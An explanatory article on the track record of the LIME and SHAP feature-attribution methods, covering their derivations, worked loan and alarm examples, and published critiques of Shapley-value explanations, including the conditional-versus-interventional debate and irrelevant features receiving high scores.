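# The track record of model-agnostic explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP

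## What LIME and SHAP compute and what was promised for them

LIME and SHAP are procedures for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Each procedure takes a trained model and one input, such as a loan application, and runs the model on many altered copies of that input. It then condenses the outputs into a list of numbers that attribute parts of the score to features such as the applicant's income or clean repayment record. Neither procedure uses the model's internal workings, so both can run on almost any model, including types developed after 2016. Much of the research since then has examined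 the drawbacks of this generality.

A model is a function fitted to data that takes an input and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will repay. Features are the parts of the input that an explanation can credit, such as income, a word in a review, or a patch of an image. If the model is a weighted sum of five features, anyone can read the weights. Random forests, which pool the votes of perhaps a thousand decision trees, and large neural networks have nothing comparable to read, so practitioners call them black boxes.

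Ribeiro and colleagues argued that a black box's accuracy score can mislead. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. When they ran LIME on one of its predictions, LIME credited words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME's list of credited words made this problem easy to see, whereas the accuracy score could not reveal it because the held-out posts came from the same collection and shared the pattern.

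LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods, meaning that they explain a model after training and are not part of its design. They are also model-agnostic, meaning that they need only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas white-box methods use internals such as a network's gradients and activations or the structure of a tree. Both produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model does, regardless of how sensible it looks to a reader. Stability is how little the attribution changes when someone recomputes it, or when the input changes in ways that should not matter.

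### The case for leaving the model closed

In 2016 the usual way to get an interpretable model was to train a short decision tree, a list of rules or a linear model with few terms, and accept whatever accuracy it reached. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued that this gives up too much. If a separate step explains the model, an engineer can choose the model for accuracy alone. Their example was predicting the sentiment of a sentence. The vocabulary is too large for a short set of rules, and a word like "not" changes the effect of the words around it, so a model that is both accurate and readable seemed unattainable.

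Separating the explanation from the model also allows the explanation to be adapted to its user. Some users want only the evidence for a prediction, others want the evidence against it, and others want to know what would have happened had a feature been different. Users also differ in how much detail they tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050. The explanation does not have to use the model's own features either. Many text models turn each word into an embedding, a vector of numbers that means nothing to people, but a separate procedure can still report its results in words.

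Model-agnostic methods were also meant to make it easier to change models. A team that commits to one interpretable model is limited to the kind of explanation it offers, and has to retrain its users if it switches to something better. With a model-agnostic method, the team can replace the model and keep the display, and it can compare two candidate models using the same kind of chart. Before LIME, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) had already pointed out in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* that users should not have to learn a new explanation method every time someone replaces the classifier. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues extended the point to future models, promising "flexibility to explain future classifiers" and explanations for any classifier, "even ones that are yet to be proposed".

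"Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning" (2016) acknowledges several limits of the approach. Explanations of single predictions may not provide an understanding of a complex model as a whole, and they may conflict, since a flexible model can use one feature in different ways depending on the others. Where law or ethics demands an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable or illegal. An interpretable model built on a few carefully chosen features is sometimes just as accurate, which removes the reason to use a black box. Users' corrections are also harder to incorporate into a model that is treated as a black box.

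The position paper holds that one can trade faithfulness against readability if it is possible to measure how faithful an explanation is, and that condition is the weak point in its case. The advantages it lists (free choice of model, easy switching and easy comparison) all come from not depending on the model's internals. They give no reason to think that inputs and outputs are enough for a faithful explanation. That reason had to come from the methods themselves.

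### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME first describes the input in terms a person can follow, using words for a text and superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) for an image. This description is a string of ones and zeros, $x'$, where a one means that the word or patch is present. The model still takes embeddings or raw pixels as input, so LIME translates between the two representations.

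LIME next creates perturbations, which are altered copies of the input with some features removed or replaced. It picks at random how many features to keep, then which ones. In text, it deletes words. In images, it greys out patches, though Lundberg and Lee describe a version that fills them with the average of neighbouring pixels. For tables of data, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), LIME replaces a feature's value with one drawn from a suitable distribution or with a fixed reference value. These choices determine which inputs the model is tested on, and so what the explanation describes.

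LIME runs the model on every copy and records the output. It then weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a copy with one word missing counts for more than a copy with most of them missing. Finally it fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one, to the weighted results. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a minimisation:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

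Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate surrogate from some family $G$ of readable models, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate imitates the black box near the input $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros for one altered copy, and $z$ is the same copy in the form the model accepts. $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images), and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. In the 2016 paper the surrogates are linear, and the penalty is infinite for any surrogate that uses more than $K$ features. Solving this exactly would take too much computation, so LIME picks $K$ features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to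 zero. It then fits ordinary least squares to those features alone and returns the coefficients as the explanation.

On a laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. It took about ten minutes to explain a prediction by Inception, Google's image classifier at the time.

The width $\sigma$ deserves more attention than the 2016 paper gives it. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME for tabular data, a very wide kernel makes every copy count, so the line summarises the model as a whole, while a very narrow one leaves almost nothing that counts except the input itself, so the fit becomes a constant that misses all the relevant information. No width is the natural meaning of "local", so someone has to choose one. The copies are also random, so two runs on the same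 input give somewhat different coefficients. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) usually reports 100 runs per example for this reason. It also notes that the standard software departs from the recipe above by fitting with ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients a little, and then showing the user only the largest ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues named two limits of LIME. First, the chosen features may be unable to express what the model does. For example, a list of present and absent image patches cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch. Second, the model may be so far from linear, even close to the input, that no linear explanation is faithful. They proposed measuring how well the explanation fits the model on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. They added that linear explanations had worked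 quite well in their experiments.

Their position paper contains a small example of the second limit. A neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad." as positive, and LIME gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad". They explain that only the two words together produce the positive rating. This is an interaction, an effect that depends on several features jointly and can't be split into separate effects. A reader who knows English will understand that "not" and "bad" must be read together, but it's less clear that anyone would recognize an interaction between features such as income and debt ratios.

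### A loan decision, explained by a straight line

The arithmetic can be done by hand for a small model, such as a bank's rule that grants a loan if the applicant has a high income (A) and either no past default (B) or a guarantor (C). The applicant in this example has all three, so the bank says yes. The output is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a removed feature counts as false. Three features can be kept or removed in only eight combinations, so no sampling is needed. The last column shows the best linear fit when all eight combinations count equally, which is LIME in its simplest form, without distance weights or a limit on features.

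| Features kept | Model output | Output of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1/4 |
| A | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 3/4 |
| A, C | 1 | 3/4 |
| B, C | 0 | 1/4 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |

Every combination occurs once, so each coefficient is the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. With income, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 3/4. Without income they are all 0, so income's coefficient is 3/4. With a clean record the average is 1/2 and without one it is 1/4, so the clean record's coefficient is 1/4. The guarantor's coefficient is also 1/4, by the same calculation. The intercept is −1/4.

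The squared errors of the line add up to 1/2. The outputs themselves vary around their mean of 3/8 by a total of 15/8, so the share of variation that the line captures is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{1/2}{15/8}=\frac{11}{15}\approx 0.73.$$

That warns a careful user that a straight line does not quite fit. It doesn't tell them where it fails.

The coefficients of the equally weighted fit are Banzhaf values from game theory, which average each feature's added effect over all subsets of the other features with equal weight. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many such methods into one framework, shows this using a 1992 result by Hammer and Holzman. Income adds nothing to an empty application and adds 1 to each of the other three combinations of B and C, so its value is 3/4. Equal weights are also a reasonable stand-in for LIME as people run it. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*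 (2023) compared the arithmetic of LIME at its default kernel widths with that of the Banzhaf value and found that the two can magnify a change in the outputs to a similar degree.

Changing the weights can change the coefficients. *Explaining by Removing* shows that if the kernel counts only the original application and the three copies with a single feature missing, each coefficient is the drop in output when that feature is removed. For this applicant, income gets 1 and the other two features get 0, because either of those two can substitute for the other. The clean record's coefficient falls from a quarter of a point to 0, although the model and the applicant are the same as before.

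### How SHAP divides the credit

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had identified that last result years earlier as a defect of the general explanation methods of their day, which altered one feature at a time. Their example was the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so both values wrongly appear irrelevant. They proposed considering every subset of features and dividing the credit by a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. In "1 OR 1", an observer who knows neither value would expect 3/4 on average. Knowing both values raises this to 1, and the rule gives each value half of the increase, or 1/8.

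The rule treats features as players who join a team one after another. Each player gets credit for whatever the team's total gains at the moment of joining, and the Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders of joining. In the loan example there are six orders:

- In the order A, B, C the answer turns to yes when B joins, and in the order A, C, B it turns when C joins.
- In the other four orders (B, A, C; B, C, A; C, A, B; C, B, A) it turns when A joins.

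Income therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, while the clean record and the guarantor get 1/6 each. Written as a formula over subsets, with $N$ for the set of $M$ features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ remain, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the chance that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. For income, the subsets of the other two features are the empty set, B alone, C alone, and both, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Income adds 0 to the empty set and 1 to each of the others, so the weighted sum is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3, which is again 2/3.

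Lundberg and Lee defined additive feature attribution as any explanation of the form $g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z'_i$, a starting value plus one number for each feature present, and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, fit it. They then set out three properties that such an explanation should have. Local accuracy requires the starting value and the attributions to add up to the model's actual output. The starting value is the output for the baseline, the reference input or data that stands in for removed features, so the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline output. Most later writers call this property completeness. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to get zero. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its attribution in the first model must be at least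 as high.

According to their theorem, only one additive explanation, the one built from Shapley values, has all three properties. They concluded that any additive method that gives different numbers breaks local accuracy or consistency, and that this is a strong reason to compute SHAP values instead. For example, the equally weighted fit of the loan model breaks local accuracy because its coefficients add up to 5/4, although removing all the features changes the output by only 1. The SHAP values add up to exactly 1. They also reported small studies in which people's own division of credit agreed with SHAP more than with LIME.

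The theorem is false as stated, though the error does little harm. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample. A method that adds features in one fixed order, and credits each with what it adds in that order alone, has all three properties. But when this method is applied to the loan in the order A, B, C, the clean record gets 1 and the guarantor gets 0, even though the rule treats them exactly alike. The theorem also needs symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features get equal credit. The economist Peyton Young used symmetry in the 1985 theorem on which the argument draws, and Lundberg and Lee (2016) still listed it as an assumption in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. A year later they called it redundant, based on a short proof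 that contains an error. Van Batenburg also found that the formula printed in the 2017 theorem does not satisfy local accuracy, and proved a corrected version that includes symmetry. Hardly anyone would object to symmetry, so the case for Shapley values survives, but it rests on four requirements, each of which is a choice about what fair division means.

### What neither list reveals

This applicant needs either the clean record or the guarantor, and having both is no better than having one. A reader can't tell this from 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 or from 3/4, 1/4, 1/4. Suppose a second bank adds up a score, with 2/3 of a point for high income, 1/6 for a clean record and 1/6 for a guarantor. SHAP gives exactly the same list for this bank's model as for the first's. But losing the guarantor would lower the applicant's score by 1/6 of a point at the second bank, while at the first it would change nothing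 unless the applicant also lost the clean record, and then the bank would refuse the loan.

The information was there during the calculation. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's formulation first computes how much each combination of features contributes beyond its parts. For the loan, income and a clean record together contribute 1, income and a guarantor together contribute 1, and all three together contribute −1. The −1 represents the substitution, since the second safeguard is superfluous once the first is in place. The Shapley value then divides each combination's contribution equally among its members, so income gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3, and each safeguard gets 1/2 − 1/3. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) describes this step as mapping $2^n$ terms into $n$ contributions. For three features, it reduces eight numbers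 to three, which loses information.

### What it means to remove a feature

The loan example took a shortcut by letting a removed feature count as false. Real models seldom accept a blank, and the formula has no say in what should fill it. Lundberg and Lee defined the output for a subset as a conditional expectation: the model's average output over all inputs that share the features still present. If only "aged 22" remains, one averages over 22-year-olds. To do this properly one has to know how every feature varies with every other, and usually nobody does. They therefore simplify in two steps:

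$$E[f(z)\mid z_S]\;\approx\;E_{z_{\bar S}}[f(z)]\;\approx\;f\bigl([z_S,\,E[z_{\bar S}]]\bigr)$$

In this notation, $z_S$ stands for the features that remain and $z_{\bar S}$ for the removed ones. The first approximation treats the features as independent, so it replaces the removed ones with values from background data, regardless of the values of those that remain. The second also treats the model as linear, so it can use a single average value instead of many draws. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had also assumed independence, to reduce computation.

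When features are related, the first approximation can create unrealistic inputs. If it keeps "aged 22" and draws "years in current job" from the background data, the altered copy may describe a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same post. Such an input is off-distribution, meaning unlike those the model receives in training or use, and there is little reason to trust the model's output for it. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, works this way by default. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the conditional average and the independent one agree only when the features are independent, and otherwise produce different Shapley values.

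The baseline matters just as much. Suppose the bank compares the successful applicant with a rejected one who also has a high income, but has a past default and no guarantor. The two differ only in B and C, so income now gets 0 and the safeguards get 1/2 each. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar reversal for a model that multiplies two numbers, and sensibly point out that neither answer is wrong, since they answer different questions. "The SHAP value of income" is therefore incomplete unless the baseline is stated. The uniqueness theorem applies after someone has chosen the baseline and the way of removing features, and doesn't determine either choice.

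### SHAP as a weighted fit

Lundberg and Lee's second theorem connects SHAP back to LIME. LIME's distance weights, its penalty and its loss are reasonable guesses, and with those guesses the fit does not give Shapley values. With one particular set of weights and no penalty, it does. An altered copy that keeps $|z'|$ of $M$ features must have the weight

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

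This is the Shapley kernel. Unlike LIME's weights, which fall steadily as more features are removed, its weights are symmetric, largest at both ends and smallest in the middle. With ten features, a copy that keeps one feature or nine has a weight of 1/10, and a copy that keeps five has a weight of 1/700. The empty and the complete input have infinite weight, so the line has to pass through those two points exactly. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes the problem as a least-squares fit with these two constraints.

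The loan can be done this way too. With three features, all six partial copies have the same weight, 1/3, so it drops out. The constraints fix the starting value at 0 and the sum of the attributions at 1. By symmetry the clean record and the guarantor share one value, $b$, which leaves $1-2b$ for income. Adding up the squared errors over the six copies gives

$$(1-2b)^2+8b^2 = 1-4b+12b^2,$$

and this is smallest at $b=1/6$. The list is 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 once more. So for three features, the whole difference between SHAP and the equally weighted fit is that SHAP's line must match the model on both the empty and the complete application. The equally weighted fit has neither constraint: its line happens to match on the complete application, but is off by 1/4 on the empty one.

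With more features, the choice of kernel also affects the attributions. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee compared the Shapley kernel with LIME's exponential kernel on two decision trees. On a tree that used only 3 of 100 features, the sizes of the attributions changed noticeably. On a tree that used all ten of its features, some attributions changed sign, so a feature that raised the prediction under one kernel lowered it under the other. They took this as an argument for their kernel, since it follows from stated requirements and LIME's does not. But anyone who rejects one of those requirements has no obvious way to choose between the two kernels.

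The link between Shapley values and regression predates SHAP. Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote that, while preparing their paper, they found an equivalent result from 1988 in econometrics. The link lets SHAP estimate all the attributions together in one regression, which needs fewer runs of the model than estimating them one at a time.

### Why exact answers double in cost

Each feature can be present or absent, so three features make $2\times2\times2=8$ copies. A fourth, such as whether the applicant owns a home, doubles that to 16, because each copy then comes in two versions, with and without it. Ten features need 1,024 runs of the model, twenty about a million, and thirty about a billion. At a thousandth of a second per run, explaining one prediction takes 17 minutes with twenty features, 12 days with thirty and 35 years with forty. Filling the gaps from background data multiplies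 the number of runs, because each copy then stands for an average over many runs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features, far fewer than a photograph or a page of text has.

Faster methods exist for particular types of model, especially decision trees, but they use the model's internals and so are not model-agnostic. Without access to the internals, the only option is to estimate Shapley values by sampling. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 procedure picked a random order of the features and a random set of replacement values. It then built two copies of the input that differed only in the feature of interest. In both copies, features earlier in the order kept their real values and later ones took the replacement values. The difference between the model's two outputs was one sample, and the average of many samples approached the Shapley value.

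They calculated that, in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature would bring 99% of the estimates to within 0.01 of the true value. The method is feasible only because this figure does not depend on the number of features. In their tests, about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably low error. Even so, for a medical data set with 279 features, explaining a single prediction of one of their models took more than an hour on a laptop of the time, and they advised against using the method on models with several hundred features or more.

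Kernel SHAP samples subsets of features instead of orderings and solves the regression on those subsets. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) describes it as a cornerstone of the SHAP software library, and many people encounter Shapley values in this form because of the library. The number of alternatives has grown quickly. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) counted 24 distinct algorithms and sorted them by how they remove features and how they estimate the result. This separation is useful because more samples reduce the estimation error but don't correct a poor choice of how to remove features.

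*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes a group of recent methods that fit something more complex than a straight line to the sampled copies. One of them, PolySHAP, fits a polynomial, which can include terms that combine several features, such as the one that makes a clean record and a guarantor substitutes for each other. It then returns the polynomial's Shapley values as its estimates, one number per feature.

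## Proofs about what a Shapley score means

The uniqueness theorem behind SHAP applies only once someone has chosen $v$, the function that gives the model's output when only some features are known. Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

Most of the argument has been about the two averages in Lundberg and Lee's paper. They defined SHAP using the conditional average, which is the model's average output over the people in the data who share the known features. They approximated it with the interventional average, which draws the other features from the whole dataset regardless of the known ones.

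### Credit for a feature the model ignores

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compared the two definitions on a model that has two features but uses only one. For example, suppose a bank's model approves loans for everyone with a high income and refuses everyone else. The other feature is home ownership. Half the people in the data have a high income and a home, and the other half have neither. The applicant has both and is approved, so the output is 1.

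| Known features | Conditional average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| income | 1 | 1 |
| home | 1 | 1/2 |
| income and home | 1 | 1 |

Two features can be added in two orders. Under the conditional definition, whichever feature comes first raises the average from 1/2 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so income and home ownership each score 1/4. Under the interventional definition, income adds 1/2 in both orders and home ownership adds nothing, so their scores are 1/2 and 0.

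The conditional answer still satisfies the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a player who never adds anything, because the axiom applies to $v$ and not to the model. Home ownership adds something to the conditional average, since it reveals the applicant's income. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, made the general point that the axioms still hold for $v$ but no longer have a natural interpretation as statements about the model. They also showed that conditional scores can break linearity. The scores for an average of two decision trees need not be the average of the trees' scores, and on a diabetes data set the discrepancy was large even for two trees of depth two.

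Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found this effect in real data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using a health survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under the conditional definition because it varies with the other features. This can be useful when a lender has deliberately excluded a protected characteristic, because a conditional score for that characteristic may expose a proxy for it. But someone who takes the score as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that the lender had used the characteristic.

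The interventional definition has a different drawback. Filling in the table requires running the model on an applicant with a high income and no home, and no such person exists in the data. This does no harm at the first bank, which ignores homes. Suppose a second bank requires both a high income and a home, and a third looks only at the home. All three banks make the same decision about everyone in the data, and the conditional scores for income and home are 1/4 and 1/4 at each. Their interventional scores differ entirely because of how the models treat off-distribution inputs. The interventional scores for income and home are 1/2 and 0 at the first bank, 1/4 and 1/4 at the second, and 0 and 1/2 at the third.

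Someone who wants to know which rule a bank follows needs those inputs, because the three rules give the same results for all the real applicants. The case for using them is weaker with a model fitted to this data. The training data fits all three rules equally well, so the model's behaviour on a rich applicant without a home may be an accident of fitting.

### Changing an input and observing a fact

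Janzing and colleagues argued that the interventional definition is the right one, and that SHAP's approximation was therefore better than its theory. They relied on a distinction from Judea Pearl's work on causality between observing that a variable has a value and setting it to that value. For example, observing that someone owns a home suggests that they have a high income, but giving them a home would not raise it.

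They separated the applicant's real attributes from the numbers that go into the model. Out in the world, income may lead to home ownership, or some third thing may lead to both. In the computer, the only causal fact that matters is that the inputs determine the output, and anyone can change one input and leave the rest alone. If $T$ is the set of inputs that someone sets by hand, Pearl's calculus gives

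$$E[Y\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=E[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})],$$

where $Y$ is the model's output and $X_{\bar T}$ stands for the remaining inputs, drawn without regard to $x_T$. The right-hand side is the interventional average. It requires no knowledge of causes in the world. Janzing and colleagues accordingly warned against attempts to "improve" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

They supported this with simulations on linear models, in which the interventional scores came closer to the true contributions. This evidence adds little, because they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which for a linear model is exactly the interventional Shapley value. The causal argument is much better, because it establishes which definition measures the effect of changing a model's inputs. It doesn't, however, make the model's response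 to an applicant who couldn't exist informative.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues called the choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Conditional averages require modelling how every subset of features relates to the rest, which means $2^d$ distributions for $d$ features. The scores also depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. Suppose a bank requires a high income and a clean record, half of all applicants have each, and the two are unrelated. For an applicant with both, each feature gets a conditional score of 3/8. If the analyst adds a column that duplicates the clean record, the score for income rises to 5/12, and the record and its duplicate get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, even though the bank's decisions have not changed. Kumar and colleagues pointed out that two fairness audits of effectively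 the same model could therefore produce different numbers.

One example of the problem with interventional averages is a data set whose third feature is the product of the first two. Changing only the third feature almost always breaks that relation, so the calculation depends on how the model behaves on inputs that could never occur.

They also criticised additivity, the axiom that a feature's score in the sum of two games must equal the sum of its scores in each. The axiom applies under either definition and suits models that are themselves sums. But when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, the Shapley value splits the output equally, whatever the feature values are. With inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3. Equal credit is reasonable in the sense that doubling any of the three doubles the output. However, subtracting 0.1 from each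 in turn lowers the output by 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the equal scores don't reflect these differences.

A Shapley score can mislead even when the model has only one feature. If $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$ and $x$ has a standard normal distribution, a person at $x=1$ gets a score of +2. Kumar and colleagues noted that this person might try to raise $x$ further, although $x=1$ already maximizes $f$.

### Choosing a definition by its use

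Chen and colleagues replied that each definition suits a different purpose, so the conflict is not a flaw in Shapley values. An applicant refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should be "true to the model". A biologist who fits a model to gene data wants to know about the biology, and many other models might have fitted the data equally well, so the explanation should be "true to the data".

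They tested both cases. For loans, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in the order of their scores. The predicted risk fell much faster with interventional scores than with conditional ones. For genes, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional scores for a sparse linear model recovered more of the 40 than interventional scores did.

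The loan result follows almost directly from the definitions, because setting a feature of a linear model to its average changes the output by exactly the interventional score. The gene result is more informative, but Chen and colleagues also found that the interventional scores reflected correlations between genes better when they switched to a type of regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. A biologist who wants scores that reflect those correlations could therefore change the model and keep the interventional definition.

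Some researchers have added causal knowledge instead. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If income leads to home ownership in the first bank's data, only the order with income first counts, and the conditional scores become 1/2 and 0. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders and uses causal knowledge to compute each feature's total effect on the prediction, which it separates into direct and indirect parts. Both methods work on any model, but they need information that the model's inputs and outputs don't contain. Kumar and colleagues considered sensitivity to such prior knowledge a significant limitation.

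Sundararajan and Najmi instead made the choice of $v$ part of the theorem. They compared three versions: conditional Shapley; Baseline Shapley, which replaces removed features with the values in one chosen reference input; and Random Baseline Shapley, which averages over many reference inputs. One of their objections to the conditional version concerned sparse data. If nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, age or debt, any one of these identifies the applicant. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, and because the Shapley value averages over all orders, every feature ends up with the same score whatever the model does. On the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise made all ten scores identical. Smoothing the data helps, but they found no principled way to decide how much.

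"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" proves that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies five axioms about the model itself, plus minor technical conditions. The first three are linearity, dummy and symmetry. The fourth requires that scores stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The fifth requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score must not fall as the feature rises. Replacing the fifth axiom with one about proportional shares singles out integrated gradients, a white-box method. For the function $(x_1+x_2)^3$, with inputs 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, Baseline Shapley gives scores of 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. Both sets of axioms look reasonable, so this form of uniqueness also depends on which set is chosen.

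The theorem leaves the choice of baseline open, which Sundararajan and Najmi regarded as partly an advantage. For a refused applicant, one can pick a baseline with the same age, so that only features the applicant could change receive credit. Where no single baseline stands out, one can draw baselines at random, but one must still choose how to draw them. At the second bank, which requires income and a home, drawing whole people from the data gives an average output of 1/2, while drawing each feature separately gives 1/4. An approved applicant's scores therefore add up to 1/2 with the first method and 3/4 with the second.

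Janzing and colleagues disagreed with Sundararajan and Najmi about symmetry. Suppose a model gives one point for a clean record and one for a guarantor, and 90% of applicants have a clean record but only 10% have a guarantor. For an applicant with both, Shapley scores computed by averaging over the data give 0.1 to the record and 0.9 to the guarantor. Sundararajan and Najmi counted such unequal scores as a breach of symmetry, because both features count equally in the model. Janzing and colleagues replied that the rarer value does more to explain why this applicant's total is above average. Their reply seems right for a comparison with the average applicant, but wrong for someone asking about the scoring rule.

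### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

Everything so far concerns the choice of $v$. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) raises an objection that applies even when the features are independent and the two main definitions of $v$ agree.

The proofs start from rules that guarantee a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the same prediction whatever the other features are. It is minimal if dropping any feature would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the earlier loan example, where approval requires income and either a clean record or a guarantor, the minimal sets are income with the record and income with the guarantor, so all three features are relevant.

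One of their functions has four features and can be pictured as an alarm that sounds only if its power is on and exactly two of its three sensors have tripped. Currently, the power is on and all three sensors have tripped, so the alarm is silent. Three tripped sensors guarantee silence whether the power is on or off, but if any sensor is left free to vary, the alarm could sound. The three sensors are therefore the only minimal set of features whose current values guarantee silence, and the power is irrelevant.

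To compute the Shapley values, treat all 16 states as equally likely. The sensors are interchangeable, so only the number of sensors already known matters:

| Sensors known to have tripped | Average output, power unknown | Average output, power on | Effect of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, the power is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three sensors, so its score is the average of the last column, 11/64, or about 0.17. The scores must add up to the actual output of 0 minus the overall average of 3/16. That leaves −23/64 for the three sensors, or about −0.12 each, so the power has the largest score in absolute terms even though it is irrelevant.

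Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such functions exist for any number of features, four or more. They build them in the same way. The output is 1 when the last feature is on and exactly one of the others is off, and the input to explain has every feature on. The Shapley values are exact, so taking more samples would not change them.

### Whether this refutes Shapley explanations

A defender can reply that relevance and average contribution answer different questions. Relevance is about whether a feature is ever needed to guarantee this outcome, while average contribution is how much learning the feature's value changes the expected output, averaged over what one might already know. Learning that the power is on doubles the chance of an alarm as long as at least one sensor is unknown, and the score of 0.17 reflects this correctly. On this view, the function disproves only the assumption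 that both questions have the same answer.

One version of this defence relies on the signs of the scores. The power has a positive score because it pushes towards an alarm, while the sensors push towards silence. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) answered that the power plays no part in changing the prediction either, since no minimal set of changes that would set off the alarm includes it. They also checked every non-constant function of four binary features and found that signs alone can't justify the ranking, because in 11.65% of the functions an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one with the same sign for at least one input.

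The reply about different questions is stronger, and it seems to work as a defence of the mathematics. A Shapley value is an average over states of partial knowledge, and nothing in its definition implies that it identifies what settled a particular case. The reply works less well as a defence of how people present the scores. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero, and a reader could easily think this applies to the alarm's power supply. Anyone who reads the largest score as the main reason for the silence will be wrong.

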